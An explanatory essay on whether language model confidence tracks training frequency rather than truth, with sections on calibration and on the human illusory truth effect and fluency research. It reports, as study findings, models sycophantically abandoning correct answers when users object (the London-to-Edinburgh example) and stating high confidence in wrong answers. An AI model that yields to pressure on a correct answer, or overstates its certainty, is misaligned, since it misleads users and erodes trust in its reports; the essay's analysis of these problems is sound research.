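# Fluency, familiarity and token probability as drivers of language model confidence

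## What do confidence, familiarity and steadfastness mean in a language model?

Given the text so far, a large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A chatbot writes its answer by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways, but because the model was first trained to predict text, each measure may partly reflect how common or predictable an answer is rather than whether it is true. This matters most when a user disagrees with the model, because confidence is the obvious basis for deciding whether the model should stick to its answer.

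A model's familiarity with something means how much it was likely exposed to it in training, whereas a person's familiarity is the sense of having met it before. Outsiders can seldom count a model's exposure directly, so they estimate it from measures of popularity, such as page views, links, or how often two names appear together.

### Why training ties probability to frequency

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and checks what probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.7 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The training procedure then adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, called the cross-entropy loss.

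Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in the training text, followed 70 times by one word and 30 times by another. The probabilities that minimise the average penalty are 0.7 and 0.3, regardless of which word makes the sentence true.

Real models do more than count, since most long stretches of text occur only once and the model has to generalise from similar ones. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) took more than 1,400 snapshots of models during pretraining and tried to predict the probability each gave to a word from three measures: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how close it is in meaning to its context. Early in training, these accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The share fell later but stayed above half even in the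 largest models, which had 12 billion parameters, a small number by current standards. Larger models relied less on the frequency of single words and more on that of longer sequences. The link between frequency and probability therefore weakens with size, at least over this range, but does not disappear.

Text probability also affects performance on tasks where it should be irrelevant, such as the mechanical task of decoding a simple cipher. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of test on o1, an OpenAI model with extra training in working through problems step by step. Its accuracy was 47% on the least probable messages and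 92% on the most probable. Both systems are now old, and the tests measured accuracy, not confidence. Still, the o1 result is a reason to doubt that reasoning training eliminates the influence of text probability.

### Two questions in one number

When a language model is asked who the first president of the United States was, the probability it gives to "George Washington" combines how likely that string is to appear after the question with how likely the claim is to be true.

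The probability a model gives a particular wording often differs from its confidence in the answer for harmless reasons. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer. The two strings have to share that answer's probability. If a model put 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 on three wordings of one fact, it would be 95% confident in the fact, though no single wording would have a probability above 0.5.

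The worrying divergence between probability and truth comes from the training text. If 70% of the passages that answer some question give the wrong name, a perfect predictor of those passages assigns a probability of 0.7 to the wrong name, which is correct by the standard of its training.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work out the relation between the two questions formally. They divide all plausible strings into a valid set V and a set of errors E, and turn the language model into a classifier by counting a string as valid when its probability exceeds 1/|E|. Then they prove that

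error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are miscalibrated at that cut-off. When the last two terms are small, a model that seldom writes errors must have probabilities that separate valid strings from invalid ones fairly well. String probability does carry information about truth, then, and it would be a mistake to treat it as mere noise about wording.

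But the theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Under that assumption, the model is prone to error on rare facts that it can't infer from a pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, but not Einstein's, which appears many times. They acknowledge that real training text contains many mistakes and that models copy them, but they don't analyze this formally. The proof therefore doesn't cover falsehoods that are both frequent and easy to predict.

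### Ways of measuring confidence

Token probability is the probability a model gives to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Most answers run to several tokens, and there is more than one way to combine them. Take an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of 0.36 | 0.71 |
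| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 1 / 0.71 | 1.41 |

The product is the plain sequence likelihood, which is the chance that the model, drawing from its own probabilities, writes exactly this answer. It shrinks with every token added. An answer twice as long with the same run of probabilities repeated would score 0.13, even though its tokens are no less probable on average. The geometric mean corrects for length and is 0.71 for both answers. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean, and it is lower when the text is easier for the model to predict. A perplexity of 1.41 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.41 equally likely tokens.

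One improbable token lowers the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities less than it lowers the geometric mean. For probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.66 and the geometric mean is 0.21. In a factual answer, the improbable token is often the one that states the fact, such as a surname or a year.

All of these depend on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took a fixed set of answers from five open models and measured the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one (AUROC, where 0.5 is a coin toss) rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

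Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in words or numbers when prompted. Researchers can measure it without access to the model's internals, so studies of commercial systems rely on it. The statement is generated text, and it tracks the token probability of the answer less closely than one might expect.

To measure P(True), Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability of "(A)". Different wordings of the answer no longer compete for the same probability, so P(True) comes closer to measuring whether the answer is true. With no worked examples in the prompt, their models' values clustered around 50% and matched accuracy poorly. With twenty examples the match was reasonable, and showing the model several of its own attempts at a short question helped it tell right answers from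 wrong. But P(True) is still a token probability from a model of human text. Kadavath and colleagues interpret it as the probability that an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)", so a widely accepted falsehood could score highly.

### How well confidence matches accuracy

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers a model holds at 80%, 80% should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers:

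ECE = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 26 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 points. Overconfidence, meaning average confidence minus accuracy, is only 4 points, because the model is underconfident on the second group, which partly cancels its overconfidence on the first.

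A low ECE does not make confidence useful for decisions. A model that assigned 79% confidence to every answer and was right 79% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help a user decide which answers to drop. Testing whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones requires a ranking measure such as AUROC.

Pretraining alone tends to produce calibrated token probabilities, because training scales them up or down wherever doing so would lower the loss. Later training can damage this calibration. The broadest recent test of stated confidence is *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026). It tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, and their answers were right 79% of the time.

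The average hides a strong pattern: the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, they guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables supply the true probability. For guesses within one year, the hardest version, the models reported 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within twenty years, they reported 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal that varies less with difficulty than accuracy does.

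Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated on this task, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Memorization may explain some of the gap, since several of the reasoning models seemed to have largely memorized the life tables, but the hard-easy pattern remained when Michael and colleagues excluded the suspect responses. Reasoning did not always help. When they showed models a mix of true and fabricated answers, 52% of them correct, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence and OpenAI's o3 averaged 54%.

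Newer systems have improved unevenly. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, because ECE depends on the choice of bands. The best models they tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most of its June 2026 models were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the July group, was off by 0.1 points.

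Overconfidence still returns on hard problems. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six laboratories, 72% of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80 out of 100. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a model on 87 open problems in geometry and analysis. The model solved nine, a success rate of 0.103, but its average stated probability of success was 0.617. Its stated probabilities were better at distinguishing the problems it solved from those it didn't (AUROC 0.714) than at matching its overall success rate.

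We can't tell from these averages whether confidence follows familiarity. A model could be too confident in popular errors and not confident enough in obscure truths, yet still have a fairly low ECE if the two cancel out within each confidence band.

### Holding an answer and giving it up

Philosophers often treat disagreement as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) uses the word for any difference in two parties' confidence in a claim, and discusses how someone who discovers such a difference should respond. Steadfastness is keeping one's answer when someone disagrees, and conciliation is moving towards the other view.

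When a user disputes an answer, a model can be right to hold firm or to change it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the capital of the UK, the model answers London, and the user calls this completely false. The model apologises and changes its answer to Edinburgh, when it should have held firm.

A test by Kalai and colleagues illustrates the opposite case. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If a user then objects that Kalai was born in autumn, the model should change its answer.

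How often a model keeps its answer when challenged doesn't show whether the answer was worth keeping. The fourteen models that Alnasser and colleagues tested kept their original claim in 65% of replies to a challenge, and the share of replies that abandoned it ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model, but these figures don't separate correct claims from wrong ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) included questions that the models had first answered incorrectly, with the user supplying the right answer. Models that yielded less to mistaken users also tended to revise less when the user was right, so making a model more stubborn in general would help it resist mistaken users but make it worse at accepting corrections.

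A model can use confidence to decide which answers to hold. The rule examined here is to pick a threshold t, hold the answer when confidence is above t, and yield when it is below. London would presumably score close to 1, while three different birthdays in three attempts suggest that no single date had much probability. The rule would therefore correctly hold London and yield on the birthday.

Similar methods are in use. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier method, Confidence Matters, that keeps high-confidence answers and re-checks the rest. The paper's own method has the model write down its claims and confidence before it reads the user's reply, so that the user's objection cannot influence what it writes. Kalai and colleagues propose a similar confidence threshold, t, for answering at all. A right answer earns 1 point,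 "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 9 when t is 0.9. Answering then raises the expected score exactly when the probability of being right exceeds t.

This scoring scheme leaves out the possibility that a user who challenges an answer knows better than the model. If a user objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, then by Bayes' rule an objection divides the odds that the answer is right by eight. Confidence of 0.9 drops to 0.53, but confidence of 0.99 drops only to 0.93. For a user of known reliability, then, a sound policy is for the model to keep its answer only if its prior confidence is above a threshold, which should be higher for a more reliable user.

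This arithmetic assumes that confidence is the probability that the answer is true. If the number used instead partly tracks how often people write the answer down, a model following the rule will still keep its answer of London, but it will keep a common mistake just as firmly when a user correctly disputes it.

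## Why do people feel surer of what is easy to process?

People, too, can believe a common mistake as firmly as a well-known fact. Psychologists have studied why since the 1970s. Unlike researchers who study a finished language model, they can choose what a person reads, how often and how legibly, without changing whether it is true.

### Repetition and judged truth

*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) reported the first experiment of this kind. People rated the truth of 60 plausible but obscure statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and one false statement was that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials (it is a rodent). Ratings rose for statements that were repeated in every session, whether they were true or false, and stayed the same for the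 rest. Psychologists call this rise the illusory truth effect.

*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 later studies and separated two measures of the effect. People's ratings of the same statement rose by an average of 0.39 standard deviations from the first rating to the second. When repeated statements were compared with new ones in the same session, the repeated ones were rated about 0.5 standard deviations higher.

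The newest pooled estimate is lower, at 0.37 standard deviations. It comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which covered 182 studies and 31,184 people. Small studies reported suspiciously large effects, a sign that weak results often go unpublished, and the estimate corrects for this. The figure was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, a difference that chance could explain. Results varied widely between studies, most of which were not preregistered, but the average effect is hard to doubt.

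We can infer little from it about any particular person, though. In *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025) measured the effect in 166 people twice, about a week apart. How strongly repetition affected someone the first time very poorly predicted how strongly it affected them the second time, probably because the usual measure is too noisy to assess individuals.

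Most experiments repeat a statement only once or twice. Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated some statements many more times in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. Participants read trivia statements and rated how interesting they were. A week later, they rated the truth of these statements and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The first experiment had 51 participants and the second had 57.

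| Earlier showings | Mean truth rating, experiment 1 | Mean truth rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, one earlier showing raised a statement's truth rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 together added 0.61. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line. The largest gain came when people met a statement for the second time, and there was no statistically significant increase beyond nine showings. If the same curve holds outside the laboratory, a claim that someone has met ten times should seem almost as true as one they have met thirty times, and a mistake could feel about as familiar as the truth even if it is less common.

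### Implausible statements and prior knowledge

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, concluded from a simulation and a preregistered experiment that repetition raises belief at every level of plausibility, even when people have better grounds for judging a statement. The measured effect was largest for ambiguous statements, but they attributed this to how such experiments measure belief.

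For example, suppose repetition adds 0.3 standard deviations to how true any statement feels, and people answer "true" whenever the feeling passes a fixed level. Acceptance would then rise from 50% to 62% for one statement, but only from 2.3% to 4.5% for a much less plausible one. An experiment of ordinary size could easily miss the smaller increase. This may be why some studies noted by Ye and colleagues found no reliable effect for extremely implausible statements.

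In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted what people knew. One example from this line of research is the statement that the fastest land animal is the leopard.

Fazio's team then compared two models of how a person decides whether a statement is true. In the first, the person searches memory for the relevant fact and relies on ease of processing only if the search fails. In the second, the person starts with ease of processing and searches memory only if the statement does not feel easy enough to accept. The second model fitted the data better, and *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) describes fluency as dominant in it.

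The order makes a large difference. Take someone who retrieves the right fact 80% of the time and otherwise guesses at even odds. Without repetition, this person accepts a false statement 10% of the time. Now let repetition create a 20% chance that ease, when it comes into play, settles the matter in favour of "true":

- knowledge first: 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.12
- ease first: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.28

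Repetition barely affects a well-informed person's error rate under the first model but nearly triples it under the second, even though the person's knowledge is unchanged.

Knowledge does protect people who have a reason to use it. Ye and colleagues estimated the later effect of repetition at 0.10 standard deviations when participants had to judge whether each statement was true the first time they saw it, compared with 0.42 when the first task had nothing to do with truth. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment in which this early fact-checking helped only people who had the relevant knowledge. Calio and colleagues describe another study in which stored knowledge tended to protect older adults but not younger ones.

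Specific information that a statement is false also counters the effect of repetition. In studies where participants received some sign that a statement was false, repetition on average made it seem slightly less true. Feedback and signs of an unreliable source worked much better than a bare label, though few experiments tested each. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

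### Ease without repetition

Repeating a statement makes it easier to read, but the reader may also remember having seen it. To measure the effect of ease alone, researchers have to vary it without repeating anything.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, used colour to vary how legible statements were. They showed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in strong blue or red and others in harder-to-read green, yellow or light blue. 229 undergraduates judged 32 of these statements, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. They called the more legible statements true more often than chance, and the less legible ones true at chance level.

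Ink colour has no bearing on whether a statement about Chilean geography is true, so this result is good evidence that ease can directly affect how true a statement seems. But the effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Dechêne and colleagues found an effect roughly four times as large when comparing repeated statements with new ones, so repetition must do more than make the words easier to see.

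This ease is called processing fluency. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) divides it into two kinds. Perceptual fluency is how easily people make out the physical form of something, such as a line of print. Conceptual fluency is how easily they grasp its meaning and relate it to what they already know. Colour affects perceptual fluency, and repetition improves both kinds.

Schwarz argues that people notice when something feels easy to process but are insensitive to the source of that ease. In one experiment, people who read exercise instructions in a difficult font expected the exercise to be more demanding. In others, people thought they had seen new items before because the items were unusually clear. Changes in ease also affect people more than a constant level of ease, so legibility should increase confidence in a statement most when the statements around it are hard to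 read.

### What repetition changes in the mind

According to the fluency account, people have learned that true statements tend to be easier to process, so they mistake the ease that comes from repetition for a sign of truth. Whether true statements really are easier to process is a separate question. Some experiments teach people the opposite, that true statements are harder to process.

Recognition is another possible explanation. People who remember coming across a claim before may count that as support for it, as they do when they say they have heard something somewhere. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, treat recollection as a controlled source of the effect and fluency as a separate, automatic one. Recognition can't explain the colour experiment, where no statement appeared twice, but it could partly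 explain why repetition has a stronger effect. Recollection can also count against a claim, if the person remembers that the source was unreliable.

People often forget where they came across a claim. Felix Speckmann and Christian Unkelbach showed participants trivia, such as that a koala's pouch opens rearward, and later asked which statements they had known before the experiment. According to The Debrief's *Truth Effect*, participants in four experiments with 773 people tended to think they had already known the repeated statements. Someone who makes this mistake has no reason to discount the claim, because it seems to be part of their general knowledge.

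A newer explanation comes from Rom and Unkelbach's *A Referential Theory of the Truth Effect* (2017), in which judged truth depends on how many references the parts of a statement have in memory and how coherently those references are linked. For example, most people know that condors are large birds, so the parts of the claim that the California condor is the world's largest bird of prey fit together even for someone who has never heard it. If "sparrow hawk" replaces "condor", the parts are all still familiar but no longer fit together. Reading a statement creates or strengthens links between its parts, and those links are already there on a second reading.

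This would explain why the exact words don't seem to matter. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 standard deviations when the second version kept the meaning but changed the wording, against 0.36 for word-for-word repetition. Only 16 results came from reworded statements and the difference was not significant, but the effect clearly doesn't depend on identical wording. They also cite Udry and Barber, who argue that a statement gains nothing from an earlier one that used the same elements inconsistently, which would mean that familiar words alone are not enough.

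The referential and fluency accounts may be compatible, because coherent links in memory may be what makes a repeated statement easy to process. Hassan and Barber read the theory this way. But links cannot be the only source of ease, because printing a sentence in dark blue makes it easier to read without adding any links in memory. It seems most likely that ease can come from several sources and that repetition draws on more than one of them.

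Decision times also point to a mixture. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* uses a diffusion model, which treats a decision as noisy evidence that builds up gradually until it reaches a boundary for "true" or "false". People read repeated items faster, and they began with a bias towards "true". When the analysis included reading time, evidence for "true" also built up faster.

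### Confidence in one's own verdict

In all these experiments, people rate how true somebody else's statement is. People deciding whether to keep their own answer when someone disagrees rely on a slightly different judgment, which is how sure they are of that answer.

Ease affects this too. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One’s Answers*, recounts an experiment in which Kelley and Lindsay (1993) exposed people to possible answers before asking them general-knowledge questions. People then recalled those answers more quickly and were more confident in them, and this held for wrong answers as well as right ones. As with truth judgments, the comparison with neighbouring items matters. Pansky and Goldsmith gave people a multiple-choice test of 30 questions and found that confidence in an answer depended on how easily it came to mind relative to earlier answers in the test, according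 to the Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?*

Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, measured people's truth judgments and their confidence separately. Participants first sorted trivia statements by subject. Ten minutes later, and again after a week, they judged a mix of repeated and new statements true or false and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. The data came from a new experiment and two earlier ones, with 29,490 judgments from 247 people in total.

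People were more confident about statements they had seen before, by 0.67 to 0.89 points when they called the statement true and by 0.23 to 0.41 points when they called it false, depending on the experiment. Whether the statement was actually true did not systematically change this pattern, and the effect of repetition was weaker after a week.

More surprisingly, repetition also made people surer when they judged a statement false. If it only made statements seem truer, people who still rejected them should have been less sure. Ease therefore appears to make a statement seem truer and also to make people more certain of whatever they decide about it. The second effect is more worrying for anyone who uses confidence to decide when to stand firm, because confidence in a verdict can rise without any new evidence for it.

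### Confidence follows the majority

A puzzling result led Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, to a related conclusion. In 1975 he gave people pairs of opposites from languages they didn't know and asked them which word had which meaning. For example, they had to decide which of *chou* and *mei* meant "beautiful" and which meant "ugly". They were right 58.1% of the time, better than chance, presumably because some sounds suggest similar meanings to everyone. More surprisingly, they had some idea of when they were right, with 54% accuracy on answers they rated as wild guesses and 66% on those they were most confident in.

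People have no obvious way to check a guess about a language they have never heard. Koriat noticed that the right answer was usually the popular one, so people might have been responding to whatever made an answer popular. To separate correctness from popularity, he repeated the task in 1976 with many word pairs for which most people chose the wrong translation. On those pairs, people were more confident in the wrong answers than in the right ones.

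The 2008 experiment applied the same method to general knowledge. Forty-one students answered 105 questions, each with two possible answers, and gave their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat deliberately included many misleading questions. Afterwards he sorted all the questions into those that at least 28 students had answered correctly, those that at least 28 had answered incorrectly, and the rest. He then correlated accuracy with confidence and with the time each student took to decide. These correlations can range from −1 to +1, and a positive correlation between accuracy and confidence means that a student was generally surer when right.

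| Type of question | Number of questions | Confidence and accuracy | Decision time and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 35 | +0.47 | −0.26 |
| Majority wrong | 13 | −0.24 | +0.20 |
| No clear majority | 57 | +0.04 | +0.01 |

Students were surer of the answer that most of them gave, and reached it faster, even on the 13 questions where that answer was wrong. On those questions their average confidence was 69.2%, although only 22.9% of their answers were correct. Koriat calls this link between confidence and the majority answer the consensuality principle. It means confidence predicts accuracy only where most people are right. The more knowledgeable half of the students showed the same pattern as the rest.

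The students could not see each other's answers, so something in each student's own thinking must have varied with the level of agreement. One possibility is how quickly they decided. At every level of agreement, students were more confident when they had decided quickly, as if they were applying the same rule to every question.

Koriat's other possible explanation is consistency, or how far the considerations a person thinks of agree. He supposes that people draw on much the same stock of considerations. If 70% of those available for a question favour the wrong answer, and each person thinks of three at random and goes with the majority, about 78% of people will choose the wrong answer. All three considerations will agree for 44% of these people, compared with 12.5% of those who choose the right answer. If people feel surer when their considerations all agree, those who are wrong will on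 average be surer than those who are right, even though everyone has weighed their own evidence in the same way. In line with this, when the students answered all the questions a second time, they repeated popular answers more consistently than unpopular ones.

The principle needs qualifying, because confidence seems to carry some information about truth beyond an answer's popularity. Koriat picked 13 of the questions that most students got right to match the 13 that most got wrong, keeping the majorities as close in size as possible. If confidence depended on consensus alone, the popular answer should have had the same advantage in both sets. Students were 15.8 percentage points surer of it when it was right, but only 4.8 points surer when it was wrong. Presumably some students knew the answers to the misleading questions, and their confidence in the minority answer offset part of the majority's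 advantage, though not enough to make the correct answer the one held with more confidence.

The same reversal occurs in memory. Brewer and Sampaio (2006), whose work Koriat reviews, tested people's recognition of sentences they had studied, some of which were designed to cause false memories. For ordinary sentences, average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.4 for correct responses and 4.8 for wrong ones. For the deceptive sentences, it was 5.0 for correct responses and 5.8 for wrong ones.

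Ease of processing affects confidence even when people can't recall an answer. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, studied people's sense that they would recognise an answer they couldn't recall. He explains this feeling by how much partial information comes to mind, whether or not it is correct. The feeling's correlation with later recognition was 0.31 for questions that mostly brought right answers to mind, and −0.18 for questions that mostly brought wrong ones.

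How well people seem to judge their own knowledge therefore depends on the questions a researcher picks. Over all 105 questions in the 2008 experiment, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.24. The same students, judging in the same way, would have shown a higher correlation if fewer of the questions had been misleading, and a negative one if enough of them had been.

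## When is familiarity a good guide to truth?

Trusting familiar statements, like trusting one's own confidence, can work well in one environment and badly in another. Psychologists use the term "ecological validity" for how strongly a cue is linked to the truth in a given environment.

### The case for trusting familiar statements

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that people are usually justified in believing what they find easy to process. They take their standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, for whom a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs at a high enough rate. Reber and Unkelbach set the bar at better than chance. They then apply Bayes' theorem, with repetition as the source of fluency. In terms of familiarity, it reads:

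P(true | familiar) = P(familiar | true) × P(true) / [P(familiar | true) × P(true) + P(familiar | false) × P(false)]

Suppose a person reads 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones, and finds 30% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones familiar. That makes 300 true statements and 100 false ones familiar, so a familiar statement is true 75% of the time. If the two rates were swapped, a familiar statement would be true only 25% of the time, even though the feeling of familiarity could be exactly the same.

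Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has already encountered, and they assume that encountering a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. Their argument therefore doesn't need a gap between the two rates, which cancel out of the formula and leave only the share of true statements among those the person has encountered. Believing fluent statements beats chance as long as that share is above a half.

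Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons to think that familiarity is a good guide to truth. The pyramid of Cheops has one true height and many possible false ones, so people should come across the true figure more often than any particular false one, unless one falsehood has become established. They also argue that speakers mostly say what they believe. One study they cite found inaccuracies in under 2% of the cancer information it checked on Wikipedia and in a professional database. However, reference works are more accurate than most sources, and Reber and Unkelbach concede that advertisers and political campaigns exploit repetition. They also say that there is little research on how closely fluency correlates with truth outside the laboratory.

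How much a person gains from using familiarity as a cue also depends on how heavily they rely on it. Relying on it more improves accuracy when most repeated statements are true and reduces it when most are false. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, participants called about 60% of repeated statements true. If 90% of the repeated statements in someone's life are true, accepting a random 60% of them gives the right verdict 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), whereas accepting all of them gives it 90% of the time. If only 10% are true, accepting a random 60% gives the right verdict 42% of the time, and accepting all of them gives it 10% of the time.

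### Two conditions that are easily confused

Most familiar statements can be true even though familiarity is a sign of falsehood. Imagine 1,000 statements, of which 900 are true, and a person who finds 200 of them familiar:

| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Unfamiliar | 740 | 60 | 92.5% |
| All | 900 | 100 | 90% |

This person is right four times out of five when believing a familiar statement, which easily meets Reber and Unkelbach's standard. But learning that a statement is familiar lowers the odds that it is true from 9:1 to 4:1. This could happen in an environment with many dull truths that people seldom repeat and a few falsehoods that they repeat constantly.

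Fluency can be strong evidence of truth even when most fluent statements are false. A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper suggested counting all possible statements, including those nobody has made. If one in 1,000 of these is true, and a person finds a third of the true ones fluent but only one in 1,000 of the false ones, then fluency raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.1% to about 25%.

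Reber and Unkelbach reply that their question concerns only the statements a person has heard or read. The restriction is fair, but it weakens their conclusion. If all of those statements become equally fluent, fluency cannot help the person tell the true ones from the false ones. Their argument supports a general trust in what one hears and reads, but it does not show that a more fluent claim deserves more trust than a less fluent one.

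Someone deciding whether to accept a single claim may only need to know what share of familiar statements are true. In a disagreement, there are two answers and at most one is right, so it makes sense for a model to use familiarity to decide which answers to keep only if familiar answers are right more often than unfamiliar ones. With the numbers in the table, a model that kept its familiar answers and changed the rest would be keeping the less reliable ones.

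### How people learn what ease means

People can learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) first showed participants statements that were obviously true or false, such as that a day has 24 hours or that aluminium is heavier than gold. For some participants, all the true statements were in easily legible colours and all the false ones were in colours that were hard to read. For others, the colours were swapped. Everyone then judged obscure statements, for example about how cactuses reproduce. Participants who had seen the false statements in legible colours judged the harder-to-read statements true more often. The reversal also appeared when Unkelbach varied ease by repeating statements instead of changing their colour.

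Later work suggests that this lesson does not always carry over so well. In two experiments, people found it harder to learn that easily processed statements were false when the ease came from repetition. People who had learned this from colours did not apply it to repeated statements. This may be because they had found repeated statements to be true all their lives, and that habit is difficult to undo in one session.

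Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, point out that Unkelbach's training statements were so easy that people could have judged them from knowledge, so it is hard to see how their reliance on fluency changed during training. They therefore used true but very obscure statements, such as the date of a volcano's latest eruption, and gave participants rigged feedback after each judgment on whether it was correct. In their first experiment, with 88 students, one group learned that legible statements were true, while the other learned that legibility was unrelated to truth. Across five experiments, people relied more on fluency when it had previously led them to answers marked correct.

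How people interpret repetition may also depend on the question they are asked. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, showed people a set of statements, then asked whether each of those statements, and some new ones, had been used as fake news on social media. In the first experiment, 49 people said yes to 52% of the repeated statements and 42% of the new ones. In a replication with 152 people, the figures were 56% and 41%. A third experiment didn't mention social media. People asked whether statements were true said yes more often to repeated ones than to new ones (69% against 51%), while people asked whether statements were false said yes less often to repeated ones (40% against 48%).

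Corneille and colleagues conclude that people interpret the same feeling of familiarity differently in different settings, because they have learned that false stories spread widely online. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. A statement used as fake news has been circulating, so a sense of having seen it before is evidence that it was used that way, whatever people think about its truth. The third experiment does rule out the idea that repetition makes people say yes to anything.

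If people learn to associate ease with truth, true statements should feel easier than false ones. In five experiments with 712 people, participants rated true statements as easier to read and true sums as easier to read or listen to. However, this held only when they already knew whether a statement was true. Ease therefore seems to go with believed truth rather than actual truth. Someone who is sure of a falsehood would presumably find it easy to read too, and would learn from experience to trust ease without any outside check on whether the belief was right.

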